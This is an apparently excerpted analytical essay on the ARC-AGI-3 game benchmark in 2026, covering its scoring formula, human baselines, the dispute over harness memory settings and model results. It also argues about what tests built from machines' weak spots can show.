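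The organisers still regarded the gains as real. They thought reasoning models had some ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but that this ability, unlike human reasoning, depended on how well training had covered the subject. By their account, existing methods could already automate a kind of task reliably if the model knew the field well and its answers could be checked. ARC puzzles meet both conditions, since the examples provide the check. Chollet and colleagues therefore expected engineering alone to close the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2, which it did within a year. They expected that matching human efficiency would take new ideas.

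They also concluded that a fixed format becomes less useful as a test over time, even when its puzzles stay secret. In March 2026 they introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the still grids and worked examples with interactive games.

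## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, 2026

A grid puzzle comes with worked examples, so the solver has all the evidence before starting. In ARC-AGI-3 the player gets a board and some controls, but no examples, rules or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at the launch on 25 March 2026, people scored 100% and frontier AI (the most capable models of the time) scored 0.26%. Less than eight months later, GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Much of the argument during those months was about the software that connected the models to the games.

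### Boards, keys and levels

Each game shows a board of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The organisers' technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell as the possible controls. Most of the difficulty lies in learning what they do. In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the player wins by recreating a pattern shown at the top left, but a newcomer sees only coloured shapes. Nothing on the board changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

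Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a program pressing keys at random sometimes wins it. Later levels keep the same mechanics but add new objects, layouts or constraints, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing these games. A player who wins the first level by luck will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

The designers used only core knowledge, which here includes gravity, bouncing and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games varied, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also simulated random players and removed games in which a level could be won more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they tolerated lucky wins on opening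 levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20, for example, about once in 355 tries.

The benchmark has 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 of them, uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models, and keeps 55 private for its contest. The public games are deliberately easier and overlap little with the hidden ones, so that practising on them helps less than it did with the grid puzzles.

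### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without mentioning AI to them. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people attempted each game, once each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

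By this standard people can solve every game, but a typical person does not. The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each public game, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same recorded games that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. People presumably did worse on the hidden games, which are harder for them too.

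The forum user momom2 described the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for machines as "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had chosen a measure that would produce it. The user objected that people score 100% by definition, whatever share of them can solve a game. The counts for the public games support this objection, but the gap at launch remains because a score of 48%, or even half that, is far above 0.5%.

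### Counting actions

The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. An action is a key press, click or other move that affects the game. Thinking and running code do not count. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI agent took to finish it, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. (The technical report prints the formula with the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%, and the formula in *Schema* (2026) agrees with the text.)

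At launch, the human baseline was the second-best result among about ten first-time players. On 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline became the median result among players who finished the level, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%.

Suppose seven people finish a level, in 14, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions, and an agent needs 40. The baseline is the median, 24, so the agent scores (24/40)² = 36%. Under the launch rule, the baseline would have been 18 and the score (18/40)² = 20%. With an even number of finishers, the baseline is the slower of the two middle results.

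ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong one could rule out the shortest route, so a baseline set by one very good run partly measured luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still could not reach 100%, because the other levels could not make up for the weak one. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

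Because the score is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions, so the lowest score for a finished level is about 4%.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that finishes only the first level gets at most 1/21, or 4.8%. If it takes three times the baseline number of actions, it gets a ninth of that, about 0.5%. An agent could therefore win the first level of every game and still have a total score similar to those at launch.

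### From under 1% to 100%

The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two harnesses that ARC Prize now uses to test models. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The provider adapter also uses memory features built by the model's developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and condense long conversations. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

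| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores in the standard column alone rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under eight months. The commonly reported jump from 7.78% to 99.9% between July and September reflects both a new model and a different harness.

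### How the spring's models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, covers 160 recorded games by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The organisers wrote a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never worked out that it should turn the bucket and then dip it to copy the target, and it scored zero.

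Models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20, a game about key combinations, was Breakout, with bricks at the top and a paddle below, and spent its actions testing that guess. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* adds that a person who knows Breakout would almost never make this mistake.

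Winning a level could even hurt play on later ones. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions with the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character. The game was about matching and pushing shapes, but the first level could be cleared without knowing that. On the second level, the model clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In the game ar25, it noticed that movements were mirrored, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

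The organisers blamed GPT-5.5's indecision on the model. They had to study it in a separate run because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal tests. OpenAI's later findings suggest another cause. A player that forgets after every move why it preferred one theory is likely to reconsider it on the next move.

### The dispute over memory

In July, OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. They found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

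The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit holds about 42 boards. On a long level, the model could lose the record of its early experiments before it finished.

OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

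Both of these figures are for the 25 public games. The 7.78% on the leaderboard and Claude Opus 5's 30.16% are for the harder semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared 38.3% with 30.2%, but the two models had played different games. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6's semi-private score was 58% of its public score. If that ratio also held with the two settings switched on, the model would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5.

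*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, in which a model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, compared with 13% and 38% with two other harnesses. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game with a score below 80 and kept the better result.

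By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several custom harnesses that scored 99% or 100% on the public games, including one that cost only $400 to run. The organisers do not treat such scores as progress towards general intelligence, because developers can study the public games before building a harness. To illustrate this, they released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

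An experiment also gave the organisers reason to leave custom harnesses out of the official results. Before the launch, they hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. They concluded that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of particular kinds of game, so counting scores achieved with it would wrongly credit that understanding to the model.

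That argument applies less well to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no knowledge of the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

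Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score. It still defends the standard harness, arguing that a shared interface makes companies' models comparable and that a future general intelligence should manage with it, because the model can write down whatever it needs. OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that these should match the settings people actually use. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so deleting that reasoning puts them in a situation they were not trained for.

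The adapter seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people. The human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next and did not have to start again from brief notes after each key press. They had no scratch pad or computer, but the adapter does not supply those either. The standard harness measures how well a model decides what to write down, which is also worth knowing.

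The standard harness is also better for comparing leading models now. In the December results Faisal reports, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored between 49.8% and 81.2% on it. With the adapters, all three scored within 2.5 points of each other, and GPT-6.2 Astra led instead of Fable 5.2.

### GPT-6 Astra

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives details of the September result. The organisers ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

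| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

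Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the adapter run in the bottom row, with reasoning effort set to none, beat the best standard run by 34 points. She also noted that press coverage, including her own outlet's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

She is right to criticize the coverage, but her headline is too strong. On the standard harness, where only the model changed, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games with settings much like the adapter's. Astra needed both the better memory and the improvement in the model itself to reach 99.9%.

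The bottom row is also a clue to which memory feature mattered. If the "none" setting really turns private reasoning off, there was no reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61-point difference presumably came from how the adapter handles long conversations. The results at the other settings can't separate the two effects, because ARC Prize switched both features on together.

The organisers had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, because they thought even an AI that solved a game would have to explore far more than a person does. Instead, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to binary, with leading models making almost no progress on a game until they understand it and then playing about as efficiently as people do.

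The human baseline is hard to beat because it includes only people who finished the level. On the public games, more than half of the attempts ended before the last level was complete. Astra therefore did better than the median successful player, and beat the typical tester by a wider margin.

The scoring formula hides how large the lead was because it caps each level's score at 115%. Without the cap, an agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline would score (1/0.5)² = 400% on a level. With the cap, it scores 115%, the same as an agent that uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. momom2 had complained that the measure could not register superhuman play, and Astra's result is an example.

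The formula counts actions but not money or energy. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, and estimates that the energy a tester's brain used on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. People are still much cheaper, although the price of a given level of AI performance has usually fallen quickly.

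Recordings of the games contain some evidence of how Astra did it. The model kept notes in its own shorthand. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn number, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. Other notes list the coordinates of each control or an ordered plan of moves. The models from the spring had trouble turning separate observations into a theory of the game, and these notes suggest that Astra had largely overcome that problem.

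In a further experiment with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the board. ARC Prize reports the result as the joint performance of model and tools, since the human testers had no such tools.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these games. A model trained after March could have practised on the public games or on imitations of them. The technical report warns of this risk, which is why the hidden games have different mechanics. The organisers call Astra's score meaningful progress but do not claim it shows general intelligence. They note that every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most problems outside a test.

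### Good at grids, poor at games

Leading models are now strong on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Many smaller and cheaper models do well only on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, according to these figures from ARC Prize.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
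| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score about two points apart on the grids and 70 points apart on the games. A high score on one test is therefore a poor guide to the score on the other, even though both rely on core knowledge and require the solver to discover the rules.

Part of the difference may come from the harness, since the list has one figure per model and does not separate standard from adapter runs. Unlike the grids, the games also require choosing the next experiment and remembering results over hundreds of moves. Developers have also been able to train on grid puzzles since 2019. The scoring formula makes the difference look larger, because finishing only the early levels of a game earns very little.

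### The offline contest

Contest entries run without internet access on one graphics card for nine hours, so they use open models that are presumably much smaller than Astra. An early version of the contest in the summer of 2025 used only three hidden games. The research group Tufa Labs won it with a score of 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and then explored as widely as it could.

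Scores on the full set of hidden games started much lower. The leaders at the end of June 2026 had 1.21% and 0.87%, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Tufa Labs was ahead again with The Duck, a system in which a 27-billion-weight model plays by writing and running short Python programs. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and that the team's gains came from better models and from showing the model the board as an image as well as text.

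The final results in December were far higher. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder did not train his model on the test games. Each of his agents tests a theory with a short series of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which ideas it has ruled out. The files remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. In June, the Duck had dropped its oldest messages, much as the standard harness did.

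Better memory can't have been the only cause of the rise, because Frieder also used a newer and larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. But SARBLOH, another system, used the same model and scored 16.53% on the hidden games. The difference of about 59 points has to come from how the teams compressed, trained and used the model.

The SARBLOH paper attributes failures more to perception than to planning, as its subtitle states. The organisers' technical report concluded instead that models can read the boards well enough. Both may be right, since the report was about the most capable commercial models and the paper was about a system small enough to run on one graphics card.

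As in the grid contest, the deciding games are private, so the 72.56% score is the best evidence that current methods can handle games of this kind that developers haven't seen. The score is well below the adapter scores in the earlier table, and no one has won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Case and Danger describe its theme as open-ended innovation. In September the organisers said they were also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

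A test of invention would need a different kind of scoring. A program can check whether a grid matches the one right answer or whether a game has been won, and ARC-AGI-3 also has a human baseline measured in key presses. An invention has no known answer or obvious number of steps, and the organisers have not yet published how they would score one.

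## What failure shows when a test was chosen because machines fail it

ARC Prize has released a new version of its test whenever models were catching up with the old one, much as Google kept replacing its CAPTCHAs. At each launch people did well and machines did badly, and many concluded that machines lacked something basic. ARC Prize did so when it published its human results for ARC-AGI-3, writing, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." (ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.) Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article from July 2026, that there is no AGI until models have saturated every version of the test. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was then 7.8%.

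Laid out in steps, the inference runs:

1. People pass the test without training for it.
2. Machines fail it.
3. A certain general ability, such as working out unfamiliar rules, is enough to pass.
4. So machines lack that general ability.
5. So they will go on failing such tests for some time.

A test may show that today's models lack an ability without giving any reason to think next year's models will lack it too.

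### Do people pass, and do machines fail?

Designers have usually shown only that some people can pass, which isn't enough to support conclusions drawn from a machine's failure. ARC Prize reports a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but that is the combined score of five to ten people. The average person scored 66% according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* and 60% according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, so the evidence that they are easy is much stronger for some puzzles than for others.

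Whether people or machines are ahead can depend on which human score is used. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2025. That was above the average person's score but 25 points below the official human score. Human figures also differ for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Alberto wrote that people reliably score above 90% on them, though the average tester scored about 48% on the public ones.

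An adult who solves a puzzle "without training" has had decades of practice at seeing, handling objects and guessing what other people want. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) roughly estimates the computation involved. If the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds before the age of 30, then learning to be an adult takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Erdil thought that the leading AI systems of 2024 had used more than that in training. A model that has never seen the test is untrained in the same sense as the adult.

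The claim that machines fail has also proved fragile because a score depends on the software around the model and the form in which it receives the task, as well as on the model itself. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, and Zeng and colleagues reached 95% with the same model and a custom harness. In the CAPTURE benchmark, better presentation raised the average score on sliders from 10.8% to 80.3%. In each case the model already had most of what the task required, so its first score was poor evidence of a missing ability.

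These tests also rarely require just one general ability. Claude Mythos 5 could tell the animals on the hCaptcha page apart before it could do so within the time limit. Nobody can name a fused Chinese idiom in GestaltBench without knowing the idiom, and some sliders require a more exact drag than most agents can make. When a task requires several things at once, failure shows that at least one is missing but not which. ARC Prize's designers reduced this problem more than most by removing language, time pressure and general knowledge from their games. But the games still required memory, which the standard harness restricted for machines while people could use their own freely.

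### Keeping the tasks a model does worst

Even if people really do pass a test that machines fail, the way designers choose tasks makes the gap look larger and more lasting than it is. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a designer tries a model on a very large number of task types. It averages 70%, and its scores on the different types follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of them lie between 55% and 85%. The designer keeps the worst 5% of the types for a new test. On a bell curve, the lowest 5% lie 2.06 standard deviations below the average, so the model's expected score on the new test is

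70 − 2.06 × 15 ≈ 39%.

If people score 95% on every type, the gap over all tasks is 25 points, and the gap on the new test is 56.

A year later there is a new model that averages 75%, with the same spread. Its score on the kept tasks depends on whether it is weak in the same places as the old model. Let r be the correlation between the two models' scores across all the task types. Then the new model's expected score on the kept tasks is

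75 − r × 31,

where 31 is the distance between the old model's average and its score on the kept tasks.

| Correlation r | New model on the kept tasks | Gain over the old model | Gap to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak spots unrelated) | 75% | 36 points | 20 points |
| 0.5 | about 60% | about 21 points | about 35 points |
| 0.9 | 47% | 8 points | 48 points |
| 1 (same weak spots) | 44% | 5 points | 51 points |

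The new model is 5 points better in every row. If its weak spots are unrelated to the old model's, its test score rises by 36 points, and a reader who knows only the test will think the model has improved dramatically. The same reader will have been too pessimistic a year earlier. Both mistakes come from treating the worst 5% of tasks as representative of the rest.

We can define the durability of a weakness as this correlation r. A low score at launch gives almost no information about r, because the launch score is 39% whatever r is. If r is 0.5, half of the extra deficit is gone after one generation of models. For a gap to last through many generations, r has to stay close to 1. If each model inherits its weak spots only from the one before, a correlation of 0.9 per generation falls to 0.59 after five.

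One could estimate r by testing the new model on both the kept tasks and a fair sample of all tasks. In the illustration, the estimate is (75 − 60) / (70 − 39), or about 0.5. Nobody can do this for ARC-AGI, because there is no agreed list of the tasks its designers could have chosen.

Chance adds to the effect because designers choose puzzles based on short trials. Next-Gen CAPTCHAs accepted a puzzle family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of 20 trial puzzles. A family that the model really solves 40% of the time would pass about one time in eight, and a retest of the same model would then show a gain. Chance can also make a family look easier for people than it is. If people had to solve all ten of their trial puzzles, a family they really solve 80% of the time would still qualify about one time in nine.

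This applies more to some tests than others. Liu and colleagues filtered puzzle families directly against a model. ARC Prize chose a kind of task, such as games without instructions, then screened individual games mainly for whether people could finish them and whether random play could win. But ARC Prize (2025) describes "easy for humans, hard for AI" as its design principle, so a kind of game that models could already play would have been a poor candidate for a new version.

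### Language tests built from a model's mistakes

Researchers who test language understanding ran into this problem several years earlier. Their tests are no longer useful for measuring leading models, but they provide the best experiments on the effects of adversarial selection.

The Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012 was an early test of this general kind, although experts wrote its items by hand and did not filter them against a model. Each item has a pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In "The bag would not go into the locker because it was too large", "it" is the bag. If "large" becomes "small", "it" is the locker. Its successor WinoGrande, a much larger set, added a filter that removed items that were easy for a model.

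SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019) asked for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Language models wrote the wrong continuations, and a filter kept those that other models could not tell from the right one. HellaSwag used the same method as SWAG with stronger models. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), each item has two passages, and the solver says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators tried to write items that would fool a particular model but be clear to another person. The researchers hoped the result would challenge "even … as yet undiscovered models".

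In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much results on a filtered test depend on the model used to filter it. They took four existing tests and 18 language models, and used each model in turn as the adversary. The filter trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the items, removed every item that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until a round removed few items. Phang and colleagues then ran all 18 models on the remaining items.

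Filtering with a stronger adversary lowered nearly every score. On one test with three possible answers, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the strongest model had filtered it, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. The models' weak spots overlapped heavily, since otherwise their scores would have stayed near their earlier averages.

When the filter used the same underlying model as the one being tested, the tested model dropped several places in the ranking, unless it was the weakest and already at the bottom. No model gained places when tested this way. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary. So r is higher between closely related models than between unrelated ones, and a test filtered against one company's model may make its competitors look better than they are.

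*Adversarial NLI* shows the same pattern. On the two rounds that annotators wrote to fool RoBERTa-Large, that model scored markedly below chance, while most others scored at chance and only the largest models of a newer family did better. Guessing would get a third of the answers right, so a lower score is a sign that somebody selected the items from the model's own errors. IllusionCAPTCHA did this by placing lures among its answers, and GPT-4o chose them 30 times out of 30.

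Phang and colleagues also looked at two tests in which five people had labelled each item, and found that the filter kept the items on which they had agreed least. These items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. A designer who searches for tasks that machines fail will collect some that have no clear answer, and these will count as machine failures unless enough people check each one.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that choosing items because a model fails them is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. They granted that it removes items a model can solve by a trivial trick and guarantees a hard test for the moment. But it also drops the skills that the model has already mastered, so the test no longer covers the whole task. And it favors models that differ from the one used to choose the items.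 If an old model and a new one each get 20% of items wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the old model scores 0% and the new one 80% on a test made of the old model's errors, though they are equally good. They added in a footnote that anybody can build a test entirely from the errors of any imperfect model.

A test chosen because machines fail it can quickly stop being hard for them. The organisers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests from 2019, invited other researchers to submit tasks but left out most of them because the model BERT already did as well as a majority vote of human workers. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did badly enough to leave room for progress. By 2021 models had effectively no room left to improve on any of the eight.

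*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) used small models to estimate how much the result on each test item varies for reasons unrelated to ability. After allowing for difficulty, this variation was about three times as large in HellaSwag as in MMLU, a set of ordinary exam questions. The suggested reason is that HellaSwag's wrong answers were made to look plausible to weak models, so the right answer scores only slightly higher and a small chance difference in training can change which answer the model picks.

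*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a test as a set of weights on levels of difficulty. Two models may look tied if most of the questions are at levels where they perform alike, and the test does not measure progress at levels where it has no questions. The paper's main example is a test with too many easy items, but the argument also covers tests with only hard ones. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, scores for direct answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from 0% to about 5%, while the models improved enormously at almost everything else. The scores accurately measured performance on the puzzles but were almost useless as a measure of general progress.

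### How long the tests lasted

The table counts each test described earlier as lasting from its introduction until the first published result in which a program passed, under the test's own scoring, at least half of a set of puzzles it had not seen.

| Test | Introduced | First program to pass half | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy | 2000 or 2001 | 2003, Mori and Malik, 83% to 92% | 2 to 3 years |
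| reCAPTCHA, distorted text | 2008 | 2014, Google's network, 99.8% | about 6 years |
| reCAPTCHA, picture grids | 2014 | 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues, 71% | about 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | late 2024, best contest entry, 55.5% | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | December 2025, Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, 54% | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | 5 months |
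| *Time Blindness* videos | 2025 | none published; best score 0% | still standing |
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | February 2026 | none published; best score 5.9% (6.4% with hints) | still standing |

The two reCAPTCHA rows, for distorted text and picture grids, overstate how long a fixed test lasted, because Google kept changing the puzzles. The tests in the last two rows are recent, and researchers have published no scores for the newest models on either.

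Half is an arbitrary threshold. For the ARC tests, using the average person's score instead gives almost the same dates. The 1% limit that Bursztein and colleagues used for CAPTCHAs would give completely different ones. ARC-AGI-1 would have lasted less than a year, since the best program in the 2020 contest solved 20%, and Asirra would have lasted about a year. A CAPTCHA has to keep out nearly every program, but a test used for measurement can stay useful until scores reach the top.

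The three ARC versions lasted 60 months, nine months and five months. Faster general progress could explain the decline, but so could two other changes. First, interest in the contest grew. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*. In 2026 the organisers awarded nearly $1 million, and 8,466 teams entered, as Faisal reports. Second, developers began building models that reason before answering. Language models that don't do this still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release, according to the technical report. The weakness was much less durable in the newer kind of model, and ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were released after that kind appeared.

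A low score on a test made of machines' weak spots may show only that a designer found those spots, but a rapid improvement can mislead too. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the style of a public set, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process to produce millions of examples. The organisers believe something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In the illustration, such training would raise the score on the kept tasks and leave the average where it was. A jump in the test score may therefore show that a company fixed the weak spots the test was made of.

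### The case for hunting weak spots

Chollet and his colleagues have a good answer to some of this, because they do not offer ARC-AGI as a sample of all tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and that this gap is by definition a moving target. ARC Prize defines AGI as the point at which nobody can find more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

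Choosing a test because machines fail it is the right way to check the claim that a system can learn whatever a person can. That claim is universal, so a single counterexample refutes it, however hard the critic looked for it. One reader of Alberto's article made this point by comparing ARC-AGI to Karl Popper's idea that science advances by trying to refute theories. On this view, a failure proves that the system is not yet as general as a person, provided it had a fair chance, but a pass proves little.

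The failure shows that there is at least one thing people learn easily and the system does not, but it does not show that the system lacks "general intelligence" as a single missing component, or how long the deficit will last.

The same argument can be applied to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human ability is specialised, because people adapt very well to the range of tasks for which they evolved and badly to others. Its examples are chess, which nearly everyone plays badly compared with a computer, and echolocation, which some other animals can do but most people cannot. In GestaltBench, the best model read 78.5% of mirrored texts and people read 37%. If designers collected tasks that models pass and people fail, people would score near zero, and the five steps above, with the roles reversed, would lead to the conclusion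 that people lack a general ability. Most people would say instead that the test was unfair, which is a reason for caution when machines fail a test chosen because they fail it.

ARC Prize's definition avoids this objection by making people the standard, so "general" means "as general as people are". A test based on it measures how closely a system's learning resembles human learning. That is reasonable to want to know, but claiming to measure it is weaker than claiming to measure intelligence itself.

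A shrinking gap should also be visible in the tests themselves, and to some extent it is. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 for one from ARC-AGI-2. The designers allowed about 20 minutes for a game in ARC-AGI-3, though most take a few minutes. Chollet made ARC-AGI-1 himself, while ARC-AGI-3 took an in-house game studio. If designers have to do more work and ask more of people to find something machines cannot do, then tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines are presumably becoming scarce. The evidence is mixed, though, because the designers wanted greater complexity in ARC-AGI-2 anyway, and other researchers have since found tasks that people do at a glance and machines fail, such as reading words hidden in a picture. For language, Bowman and Dahl suggested a regular contest that compares how hard it is to find valid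 failures for each system. No ARC leaderboard measures that difficulty directly.

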